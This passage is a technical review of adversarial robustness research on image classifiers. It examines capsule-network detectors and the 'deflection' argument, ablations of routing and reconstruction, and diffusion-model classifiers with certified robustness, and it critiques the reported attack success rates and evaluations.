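The architecture tables for SVHN and CIFAR-10 both list one routing iteration. If Qin and colleagues count iterations as in the 2017 paper, the deflecting model's results can't come from agreement among votes. This is an inference from the architecture, and Qin and colleagues don't present the model as a capsule network without agreement.

A single pass ends before agreement can change the coupling coefficients. With $K$ output capsules and $N$ votes for each, it gives class $j$ the weighted sum

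$$s_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{u}_{j|i} = \frac{N}{K}\,\bar{u}_j$$

where $\bar{u}_j$ is the average vote. The classes' sums are therefore their average votes multiplied by the same constant, unless the network learned unequal starting scores.

Vote-Attack uses the squashed average of the votes, and *Learning with Capsules* describes it the same way. On the deflecting model, that average would point in the same direction as the output capsule that an ordinary attack uses, and the class with the longest average vote would be the class the network predicts. The two attacks would differ only in how they scale the summed votes before squashing.

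The difference in scale could still affect how strong the attack is. If the deflecting model squashes its outputs as the 2017 network does, an ordinary attack would give the correct class too little influence on the gradient, as it does in Gu and colleagues' network. Squashing the much shorter average votes would remove most of that imbalance, which could change the sign of the gradient at some pixels.

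Running Vote-Attack on this model would therefore be informative even though there is no routing to bypass. Gu and colleagues' experiments did not separate the effect of iterative routing from that of the scaling before squashing. If Vote-Attack were much stronger than PGD on this model, the scaling would have to be responsible. If it were no stronger, that would strengthen the case that iterative routing was responsible in their own network.

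Gu and colleagues suspected that several rounds of routing give the attacker misleading gradients, but this network has only one round, so that can't explain PGD's 49.3% success rate on CIFAR-10. The classifier may really be harder to fool at 8/255, or the squashing or some other layer may be keeping PGD from finding errors. PGD's 96.0% success rate on SVHN shows that the design doesn't reliably stop it, although the budget there was twice as large.

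### Review and independent testing

The evidence for the deflecting model comes from the people who built it. When Synced reported on Frosst's talk in November 2019, the paper on the model was available through the review site for ICLR 2020. It appeared as a preprint in February 2020. Qin's doctoral thesis, *Detecting, Diagnosing, Deflecting and Designing Adversarial Attacks* (2020), lists it as submitted to that year's Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), but lists the earlier paper on class-conditional reconstructions as an ICLR 2020 publication.

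As of October 2026, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* appears to have no peer-reviewed conference or journal version. It is a chapter of the thesis, which a committee at the University of California San Diego approved, but the committee's chair, Garrison Cottrell, was also a co-author of the paper.

Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on the model either. Gu and colleagues attacked a reconstruction detector, but it used the original 2017 architecture and only the threshold test, so their results don't apply to the deflecting model. An outside evaluation would need to run an untargeted attack on all three detectors, using several random starts and including a term for the local best test in its objective. It should report both the success rate and the undetected rate. It would also need a CNN with the same background features, decoder and detectors for comparison, because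 the deflecting model may depend little on the routing that originally distinguished capsule networks from CNNs.

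## Whether undetected attacks come to look like the target class

An attack that fools the deflecting model and passes all three detectors is included in the undetected rate as a failure of the defence. Qin and colleagues argue that many of these attacks should not count as failures, because the attacker has changed what the picture shows.

### The deflection argument

Take an attacker who starts with a photograph of an 8 and wants the network to read it as a 3. The argument has four steps:

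1. The attacker changes the image within the budget until the network outputs 3 and no detector flags it.
2. People who see only the finished image also read it as a 3.
3. An adversarial example is an image that the model gets wrong, and for a picture of a digit the right answer is the one people give.
4. The network has therefore made no error, and the attack should not count against it.

The third step departs from the usual scoring. Robust accuracy and the undetected rate are both calculated with the original label as the correct one, on the assumption that a change within the budget can't alter what a person sees. Qin and colleagues (2019) accept that assumption for standard attacks on CNNs, where following the gradient normally leaves the picture looking much the same, but argue that it fails for capsule networks.

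The argument seems right for an image that people really do read as a 3, since the network is not at fault for classifying it as one. But the system that uses the network can still fail. If a delivery service reads house numbers from photographs, and someone changes an 8 to a 3 before the software processes the image, the parcel still goes to the wrong house. The argument also doesn't cover images that people find ambiguous. And deflection can end the cycle of defences and attacks only if it happens to nearly all undetected attacks.

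### The first target-like images

In 2018, Frosst and colleagues noticed undetected attacks coming to look like the target class when they used R-BIM, the reconstructive version of BIM. They ran 100 steps of size 0.01 and let the limit on each pixel's total change grow with the number of steps. By the end the limit was 1.0, so a pixel that moved in the same direction at every step could go from black to white.

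They attacked ten random SVHN images with 0 as the target and reported that several of the results looked like 0s. They described these as effectively "not adversarial images at all". This is weak evidence, because the budget lets the attacker turn any picture into any other and the reconstruction term rewards moving the image towards the decoder's reconstruction of a 0, so at least one result would be expected to look like a 0.

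On Fashion-MNIST, with trousers as the target, only the attacks on the capsule network produced images that resembled trousers, although both CNNs also had decoders and faced the same attack. Frosst and colleagues picked the images at random from the successful attacks. No attack on the capsule network turned a shoe into trousers, which suggests that some changes of class were too large for the attack even without a tight limit on the perturbation.

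In 2019, Qin and colleagues cut the budget to 25/255, about a tenth of the pixel range. They ran R-PGD on SVHN, again with 0 as the target, and showed a random sample of the successful attacks that escaped detection. Many of the images made against the capsule network looked like 0s, while those made against the CNNs rarely did.

The CNN images came from the same attack and had passed the same kind of detector, which makes this comparison fairer. But the researchers judged the images themselves and gave no count beyond "many", which could mean half of the undetected attacks or a tenth. The targeted undetected rate for the capsule network on SVHN was 79.2%, so the rate of real undetected errors would be about 40% if half of those attacks were deflected and about 71% if a tenth were.

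### Which classes an attacker can swap

In the same paper, Qin and colleagues say they would rather a network mistake a shirt for a T-shirt than a bag for a sweater, since people could make the first mistake. They also ran targeted R-PGD at 25/255 between every pair of classes in Fashion-MNIST and plotted the success rate for each pair.

On the capsule network, the attacks' success rate varied a great deal from one pair of classes to another and was highest between classes that look alike. On the two CNNs, it varied much less and was not related to visual similarity.

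Part of that contrast is a ceiling effect, because an attack that works on nearly every pair of classes must work on similar and dissimilar pairs alike. When success rates average $m$, their standard deviation across pairs can't exceed $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. Targeted R-PGD succeeded about 54% of the time on the capsule network, so the standard deviation could be as high as 50 percentage points. On CNN+R it succeeded about 95% of the time, so the limit was 23. A better test would be to shrink the attack budget for the CNNs until the average success rate matched the capsule network's, and then check whether the remaining errors also fell between similar classes.

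The matrix also does not show how the attacked images look. If an invisible change makes the network classify a shirt as a T-shirt, the result is still an adversarial example, even though the two classes are easy to confuse. At most, the matrix suggests that the capsule network uses some of the same features as people.

### The human study

For the deflecting model, Qin and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label SVHN images as digits from 0 to 9. If an image contained several digits, participants were to label the one nearest the centre. They had no time limit and knew only that the task was for research.

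Each image came at random from one of five sets:

- clean test images
- black-box PGD and CC-PGD attacks that fooled the deflecting model and escaped its detectors
- white-box PGD and CC-PGD attacks that did the same
- black-box PGD attacks that fooled a standard CNN
- white-box PGD attacks that fooled the same CNN

The CNN had the same architecture as the deflecting model's classifier, except that a convolutional layer replaced the capsule layer. All the attacks had a budget of 16/255. Participants labelled 1,500 images in total, and five different people labelled each one.

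People labelled 69.7% of the successful, undetected black-box attacks on the deflecting model as the attacker's target class, compared with 14.3% of the successful black-box attacks on the CNN. White-box attacks on the deflecting model resembled the target class less often than black-box attacks did.

Chance can't explain a gap of 55 percentage points. If the sets were of equal size, each had 300 images, and the margin of error on 69.7% would be about five points. The study therefore shows that changes within a standard budget can alter what people see, and that the undetected rate on SVHN includes images that people and the network classify the same way. It is harder to say how much of this is due to the defence.

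### What the 69.7% measures

Qin and colleagues describe the 69.7% as a percentage of uniformly labelled images, meaning those on which all five people agreed, but it may be a percentage of all the images. On the first reading, if people agreed on 200 of 300 images, about 139 were deflected, or 46% of the set. On the second, the figure is conservative, because an image that four of five people read as the target would not count. Qin and colleagues also write that people unanimously assigned about 70% of the undetected attacks to the target class, which fits the second reading.

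A larger problem is that attacks on the deflecting model had to pass three detectors, while those on the CNN had to pass none. The detectors are designed to reject images that don't look like their predicted class, so the attacks that pass should look more like the target class, even if attacking the deflecting model doesn't produce target-like images any more often than attacking a CNN.

Filtering alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose that 143 of 1,000 successful attacks on the CNN look like the target, as in the study. A detector that passed all 143 and caught 795 of the other 857 (roughly 93%) would leave 205 images, of which about 70% look like the target. That detection rate is demanding but plausible, since on SVHN the three detectors caught about nine in ten of the white-box PGD attacks that fooled the deflecting model. They were less effective against CC-PGD, which supplied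 some of the images in the study, so filtering probably explains only part of the gap.

The attacks also differed, since only the images made against the deflecting model included ones from CC-PGD, an attack designed to make the target capsule's reconstruction match the image. Running the same attacks on a CNN with the same decoder and detectors would have separated these influences.

Black-box attacks entered the sample only if they succeeded. On SVHN, black-box PGD fooled the deflecting model in 28.7% of attempts and black-box CC-PGD in 37.0%. An image that fools a network the attacker couldn't inspect has to contain something that more than one network recognises, and people are more likely to recognise it too. A white-box attack can exploit the peculiarities of one network, which may be why it produced fewer deflected images.

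Qin and colleagues emphasise the black-box result because they consider black-box attacks more practical and challenging. Many real attackers lack access to the model. But a claim to have ended the cycle has to hold against white-box attackers, who have always been the ones to break defences. Deflection was less common under white-box attacks.

### Transfer as a second check

The black-box success rates provide a rough test of deflection without human judges. If an image really looks like a 3, a second network should also classify it as a 3.

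| Dataset | PGD, white-box | PGD, black-box | CC-PGD, white-box | CC-PGD, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.0% | 28.7% | 69.0% | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 15.5% | 46.8% | 12.9% |

On SVHN, CC-PGD fooled the network less often than PGD when the attacker had full access to the network, but more often when the attack was transferred from another network. This would be expected if evading the detectors forces the attacker to make the image look more like the target digit. On CIFAR-10, CC-PGD did not transfer better than PGD.

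The same figures limit how common deflection can be. If the deflecting model classifies deflected digits as accurately as clean SVHN digits, about 96.5% of them should transfer. Only 37.0% of all CC-PGD images transferred, so at most about 38% can have been deflected. That is little more than half of CC-PGD's successes against the substitute network, assuming it also fools that network about 69% of the time. The limit would be higher if altered digits are harder for a network to classify than clean ones. It also covers all attacks, before the detectors remove any, so deflection could make up a larger share of undetected attacks.

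### How a small budget can change a digit

Qin and colleagues compared the pixel values of clean and deflected images and confirmed that no pixel had changed by more than the budget of 16/255. Changes this small can turn one digit into another, probably because some digits contrast only weakly with their background. Suppose a wall has a brightness of 150 and the digit painted on it 134. An attacker can lighten the old strokes by 16 levels so that they match the wall, and darken the wall by 16 levels to form new strokes that are exactly as visible as the old ones.

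If the old strokes differ in brightness from the wall by between one and two times the budget, the attacker can still erase them by shifting the brightness of both strokes and wall towards each other, but the new digit will be fainter. The table gives both limits in brightness levels out of 255.

| Images | Budget | Can replace a digit with contrast up to | Can erase a digit with contrast up to |
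|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, human study | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| SVHN, R-PGD in 2019 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| MNIST | 76 | 76 | 153 |

On MNIST the contrast is close to 255, so even the much larger budget leaves the original digit visible. On SVHN, some photographs are dim or faded enough for the attacker to repaint them. Others need only a small change, such as removing two short strokes to turn an 8 into a 3.

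If a test set contains such images, a classifier that always gave the same label as people would score below 100% in robust accuracy, because its label would count as an error whenever the attack had changed the digit. A fixed budget is therefore too strict for faint images, although it may be reasonable for the rest.

Gu and colleagues saw the same unevenness on the original capsule architecture, with a perturbation budget of about 12/255. They attacked randomly selected SVHN images with 0 as the target, varying the weight on the reconstruction error. Some of the attacked images looked like 0s to the human eye, but others did not, particularly those with a large digit or thin strokes.

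They present these pictures as undetected adversarial examples. If all the pictures did fool the network, the ones that still show their original digit are undetected errors, and the deflection argument doesn't apply to them.

Gu and colleagues found no obvious visual difference between the images from Caps-Attack and those from Vote-Attack, although Vote-Attack fools the network and escapes detection more often. In their main SVHN experiment, which used a different capsule network and no detector, PGD perturbations under the two attacks also had almost the same average length, 1.65 and 1.64. Vote-Attack's extra successes don't seem to come from making images look more like the target class, so there is little reason to think that deflection offsets them.

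The evidence for colour photographs is much weaker. Qin and colleagues show one selected CIFAR-10 example per class, made with a perturbation limit of 25/255, about three times the 8/255 in their other CIFAR-10 experiments. They concede that attacks on this dataset do not reliably resemble the target class and are only harder to identify than clean images. Making a photograph look like another class takes more than removing a few strokes, as one might with a digit. The undetected rate of 28.9% on CIFAR-10 should therefore stand more or less as reported, without being lowered to account for deflection.

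### Target-like images without capsules

Some classifiers other than capsule networks also have this property. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) explain in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that changing an image to raise a standard CNN's score for a target class usually gives a grainy version of the original. They credit Santurkar and colleagues (2019) with showing that the same procedure on an adversarially trained network produces images that closely resemble the target class. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients.

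Kaur and colleagues found the same effect under randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. They suggest it may be a general property of robust classifiers. If so, the standard CNN was a poor choice as the only baseline in the human study, because standard networks are the least likely to produce target-like images. An adversarially trained CNN, attacked at the same 16/255, might have narrowed the gap considerably.

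Target-like images are also an unreliable sign that a network is hard to fool. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports such images for networks adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget, which are not highly robust but classify clean images about as accurately as standard networks. The deflecting model seems similar on SVHN, where white-box PGD fooled it 96% of the time.

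Still, perceptually aligned gradients and robustness are connected. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that they became significantly more robust. Robustness increased with better alignment, and adding the same objective to adversarial training also improved robustness. This supports Qin and colleagues' view that a network should rely on the features people use, though it gives no reason to build that network from capsules.

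*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) describes the mechanism as still unclear and proposes an explanation based on the manifold of realistic images, the small fraction of possible pixel patterns that look like real pictures. If a classifier ignores changes that lead away from this manifold, its gradient lies mostly along the manifold, and an attacker who follows the gradient moves from one realistic picture towards another. In 2018, Frosst and colleagues had similarly concluded from their R-BIM images that the gradient seemed to align with the true data manifold.

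However, the decoder is a simpler explanation for the target-class features in images made with R-BIM, R-PGD and CC-PGD. These attacks all follow the decoder's gradient as well as the classifier's, so the features could come from either. Images made with plain PGD would isolate the classifier's contribution, but the human study pooled them with CC-PGD images.

These attacks had to stay within the budget, but none was designed to keep the original digit recognisable to a person. An attacker who wanted to avoid deflection could add that goal by using an adversarially trained CNN as a rough stand-in for human judgement and penalising any change that made it stop classifying the image as an 8. Neither Qin and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues tried such an attack. If it rarely got past the detectors, that would be much better evidence that undetected attacks have to resemble their target than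 results from attackers who had no reason to prevent the resemblance.

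## What routing and reconstruction each contribute

The 2017 capsule network differs from an ordinary CNN in five ways: separate vote matrices for every primary capsule, a routing procedure, the squashing function, the margin loss, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from one class capsule. Most of the attack experiments in earlier sections compared the whole network with a CNN, so they don't isolate the effect of each part. Gu and colleagues changed or removed these parts one at a time in a second 2021 paper, *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*.

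The paper by Gu and colleagues tests networks on shifted, distorted and overlapping digits, and examines how compactly they represent an object's properties. Despite its title, it includes no adversarial attacks. Gu and colleagues write that the arms race between attacks and defences makes it difficult to reach a solid conclusion on adversarial robustness, and they leave that question aside. Gu's thesis also separates the two subjects, covering Vote-Attack in its own chapter. The experiments are still relevant here because they test whether routing works as its designers expected on unattacked images.

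### Distorted and overlapping digits

For the first test, Gu and colleagues trained the networks on MNIST digits placed at random on a larger black background. They then tested them on AffNIST, a set of MNIST digits rotated by up to 20 degrees, sheared, stretched or shrunk, and shifted by up to 8 pixels. They stopped training each network at about 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits, so differences on AffNIST don't come from unequal clean accuracy.

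| Network | Parameters (millions) | AffNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN from the 2017 capsule paper | 35.4 | 66% |
| Original capsule network | 13.5 | 79% |
| Original capsule network without routing | 13.5 | 81.81% |
| CNN with global average pooling | 5.3 | 94.11% |

The 13-point lead that Sabour and colleagues presented as evidence for capsules was over a weak baseline CNN. That CNN passed its features to fully connected layers, which have separate weights for every position, so different weights apply when a digit moves or stretches. Global average pooling, already common in image classifiers, replaces each filter's grid of responses with its mean, which changes much less when a digit moves. A CNN that added this pooling to the capsule network's own two convolutional layers beat the capsule network by 15 points.

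Gu and colleagues attribute the capsule network's lead over the 2017 baseline to its larger filters, which are 9 by 9 pixels instead of 5 by 5. Filter size is probably only part of the explanation. When both networks used 5 by 5 filters, the lead shrank to about 4 points, and with 3 by 3 filters the capsule network fell behind. But when both used 7 by 7 filters, the capsule network led by about 9 points, because larger filters helped it a great deal and the fully connected CNN hardly at all.

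The more detailed experiments on AffNIST started from a simplified capsule network, which has no routing and shares its vote matrices among the primary capsules. The experiments on overlapping digits, where the network has to identify both digits, started from the original design. Each table entry gives the accuracy without the component and then with it, in per cent.

| Component | Distorted digits | Overlapping digits |
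|---|---|---|
| Routing | 93.55 / 90.07 | 90.07 / 93.26 |
| Separate vote matrices | 93.55 / 80.49 | 86.44 / 93.26 |
| Squashing | 80.42 / 93.55 | 87.24 / 93.26 |
| Margin loss (instead of cross-entropy) | 94.67 / 93.55 | 91.19 / 93.26 |
| Reconstruction from the correct class | 93.49 / 93.55 | 90.17 / 93.26 |

Routing lowered accuracy on distorted digits by about 3.5 points, more than the variation between runs. Gu and colleagues suggest that a plain average of the votes combines information from the whole image better than routing does. This result is awkward for the original argument that agreement among parts would help a network recognise an object whose parts had all moved together.

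Routing raised accuracy on overlapping digits by about 3 points, in line with Sabour and colleagues' comparison of one routing pass with three. Gu and colleagues attribute this gain to extra modelling capacity, which the separate vote matrices also provide. A fully connected CNN with large filters reached 97.11%, against 95.18% for the capsule network, in their best runs. The CNN with global average pooling did much worse than the capsule network because averaging over positions mixes the two digits. Gu and colleagues needed a different CNN to beat the capsule network on each test, and they acknowledge that no single CNN beat it on all of them.

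Reconstruction made no difference on distorted digits and added 3 points on overlapping ones. That gain didn't depend on conditioning the decoder on one class, since a decoder that received all the capsules did almost as well (93.19%). On distorted digits, the unconditional decoder was the best of the three options, at 95.09%. So there is little reason to rebuild the image from one class only when recognising unattacked digits.

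### Compact representations

Class-conditional reconstruction did clearly affect what the capsules encode. Ideally, only one of a capsule's 16 values would change when a digit rotates. Gu and colleagues rotated, shifted, scaled and sheared digits in small steps, recorded how much each value varied, and measured how far this variation was from being spread evenly across the values. The score is zero if every value varies equally and about 2.8 (the natural logarithm of 16) if only one varies.

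The baseline was a CNN whose decoder received all its features. Restricting the decoder to the correct class raised the score by a factor of 2 to 19, depending on the type of change. Adding the squashing function raised it further. The resulting network is equivalent to a capsule network without routing. With routing, the scores were 5 to 24 times lower. The best score was only 0.32, so none of these networks came close to giving each property its own value.

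These measurements show that a class-conditional decoder both reads the classifier's features and changes which features it learns. An experiment that changes the decoder may therefore also change how easy the classifier is to fool. The measurements don't directly test resistance to attacks, however, and an attacker may find a single value that records a digit's slant just as easy to change as 16 values that record it together.

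### One capsule or all of them

In the 2019 detection paper, Qin and colleagues tested the effect of conditioning under attack. They used R-PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Their capsule network classified 92.2% of clean images correctly. They compared three ways of passing capsules to the decoder:

- The standard version keeps the winning capsule's values in their usual place and sets all the others to zero.
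- "CapsNet All" passes on every class capsule's values.
- The DeepCaps version passes on only the winning capsule's values, as one short vector with no zeros around it.

At the same false positive rate, the standard version had the lowest undetected rate, the DeepCaps version was slightly worse, and CapsNet All was the worst. Qin and colleagues published these results as curves without exact rates, so the differences are hard to quantify.

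CapsNet All does poorly because its decoder has the same weakness as CNN+R's. If an attacker makes the network classify a cat as a dog, the decoder can still redraw the cat from the losing capsule's values.

The DeepCaps result is less clear, partly because Qin and colleagues describe that version in two ways. In the text, they say the decoder receives the class information "more explicitly", but in the caption to the curves they call the information class-independent. The caption seems closer to the design. In the standard version, the position of the non-zero values identifies the winning class. In the DeepCaps version, the decoder receives a single short vector, always in the same position, so the class has to be inferred from the values themselves. An attacker might then find values for "dog" that the decoder reconstructs as something like a cat. But if the DeepCaps version also kept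 its own deeper feature layers, the decoder's input wasn't the only difference between the two versions.

This is reasonable evidence that conditioning on the predicted class helps a capsule network detect attacks, even when the attacker is trying to evade the detector. The evidence from CNNs is weaker, because CNN+CR did better than CNN+R against some attacks and worse against others. Without the success rates for the three versions, it is also unclear whether the standard decoder detected more of the successful attacks or whether training with it made the classifier harder to fool.

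The comparison doesn't show what routing contributes, because every version includes it. The obvious experiment would use four networks, one for each combination of routing or no routing with a conditional or unconditional decoder. All four would need the same feature layers and an attack that combines R-PGD with Vote-Attack, so that the attack wouldn't miss errors because of routing. Gu and colleagues had already built a suitable network without routing for their compactness test, but they didn't attack it.

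The indirect evidence doesn't support the idea that routing contributes to robustness. The deflecting model apparently uses a single routing pass, which is too few for agreement to affect the result, and after adversarial training, a capsule network with iterative routing was no more robust than a CNN.

### Analysis by synthesis

The idea of testing an image against a model of each class also developed outside capsule networks. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues), a preprint from May 2018, six months before DARCCC, proposed a classifier that learns how the images of each digit are distributed and labels a new image by how well each model accounts for it. This approach is called analysis by synthesis.

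A capsule network classifies the image first, then reconstructs it once from the chosen class. Analysis by synthesis must try every class before answering, which takes more computation, as Qin and colleagues point out. The deflecting model's local best detector lies between the two, since it compares the reconstructions from all the classes but uses them only to reject an image. If the network instead output the class with the closest reconstruction, it would be doing a basic form of analysis by synthesis.

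Schott and colleagues tested their model against several attacks, including transferred images, methods that need no gradients, and an attack designed around the model's own structure. They reported the best robustness then known on MNIST under three measures of perturbation size. They also found that most of the adversarial examples had moved a long way towards the point where a person would hesitate between the original digit and the wrong one. Qin and colleagues later observed something similar with capsule networks. But the classes in MNIST are easy to model, and it was less clear whether the approach would work on photographs.

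### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, made this possible. In training, the developer adds random noise to a picture and the network learns to predict that noise, often with the picture's class as an extra input. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned such a network into a classifier. They add noise to the image they want to classify, ask the network to predict the noise under each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest error. The probability of class $y$ is

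$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(-E_y)}{\sum_k \exp(-E_k)}, \qquad E_y = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the image with noise $\epsilon$ added at level $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that noise, and $w_t$ is a weight for each level. With two classes and errors of 3 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88.

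Predicting the noise is equivalent to reconstructing the clean image, so a diffusion model given a class label performs class-conditional reconstruction without capsules. It also addresses the capsule decoder's difficulty with backgrounds. The diffusion model starts from a noisy copy of the photograph, so it can restore a sofa in the background whether the label is "dog" or "cat", and the errors for the two labels differ mainly in the parts of the image that depend on the label.

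On its own, the diffusion classifier reached 35.94% robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 0% to 8.2% for earlier generative classifiers. Chen and colleagues then added a step before classification, called likelihood maximisation. It adjusts the image to raise its estimated likelihood under the diffusion model, without using a class label, and changes no pixel by more than 8/255. The complete system classified 89.85% of clean images and 75.67% of attacked images correctly. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison classified 70.90% of attacked images correctly, a difference of about 24 of the 512 images.

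Chen and colleagues also combined likelihood maximisation with an ordinary classifier, which helps show what the class-conditional part adds. Likelihood maximisation can use all the noise levels at every step, or one level chosen at random. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for the full diffusion classifier, which is slower than the version that achieved 75.67%.

| Adjustment before classification | Ordinary classifier | Diffusion classifier |
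|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 35.94 |
| All noise levels at each step | 2.34 | 73.24 |
| One random noise level at each step | 71.68 | 80.07 |

When the adjustment used all the noise levels, almost all the robustness depended on following it with a diffusion classifier. With random levels, an ordinary classifier did nearly as well. The jump from 2.34% to 71.68% is somewhat suspect, because randomness can make an attack fail even when the classifier isn't robust. Chen and colleagues argue that the randomness smooths the classifier's behaviour, and that they allowed for it by averaging gradients over repeated runs. The 73.24% result is better evidence for class-conditional generation, since it depends less on randomness.

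Another of their experiments separates the effect of the training from that of the architecture. They trained a modified diffusion network directly to classify, using a cross-entropy loss. It reached 82.48% accuracy on clean test images and 0% under attack, and it also lost its ability to generate images. They suspect that learning to remove noise, unlike learning to classify, forces a network to use robust features.

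### How far the diffusion results can be trusted

The adaptive attacks on the diffusion classifier come from the paper that introduced it, as with the capsule detectors. The main attack ignores the likelihood maximisation step when it computes gradients. An attack using exact gradients needed so much memory that it was tested only with one iteration of that step instead of the usual five. With one iteration, the two attacks gave almost the same robust accuracy, 69.53% and 69.92%. A further attack, which also optimised the altered image to look typical to the diffusion model, was no stronger.

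DiffPure, an earlier defence, uses a diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Chen and colleagues recently used a better attack to reduce its robust accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53%. A better attack may also reduce the robust accuracy of their own defence.

The diffusion classifier has an advantage over adversarially trained networks because it isn't trained against a particular attack. Under an attack that warps the image instead of changing pixel values within a set limit, it kept 89.45% accuracy, while networks adversarially trained on pixel changes fell to about 5% or less. Its lead is less certain on larger photographs. On nine broad classes from ImageNet at 4/255, it scored 58.40% and the best adversarially trained network scored 56.64%, a difference of four or five images out of 256.

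Certification answers some of the doubts about weak attacks. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, combined diffusion classifiers with randomised smoothing, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image. If $p_A$ is a lower bound on the leading class's share of the copies and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

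can change the answer, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the guaranteed radius is about 0.58. The guarantee has a small chance of error, because the shares come from a sample.

On 512 CIFAR-10 images, the method certified correct answers for 82.2% within a Euclidean distance of 0.25 and for 70.7% within 0.5. The best earlier method, which removed the noise with a diffusion model and then used an ordinary classifier, certified about 6 points less at each distance. A radius of 0.5 covers every attack that changes each pixel value by up to about 2.3 brightness levels, but the 8/255 budget allows changes of up to 8, so the certificates don't confirm the 75.67%.

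Both methods require a lot of computation. On one graphics card, the faster version of the 2023 system took 1.43 seconds to classify an image and the full diffusion classifier with random levels took 9.86 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. Chen and colleagues say certification takes between $10^8$ and $10^9$ network evaluations per image. Their formula multiplies 10,000 noisy copies by ten classes and by 100 or 1,000 noise levels, which gives a tenth of that. Either figure is too high for routine use.

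Adversarial training remains the standard approach. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that all the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on it, and mentions diffusion classifiers as a separate line of research. The paper uses diffusion models to improve adversarial training, by generating extra training images and by guiding the features the classifier learns. As of October 2026, nobody outside the original group appears to have published an attack designed to break the diffusion classifier.
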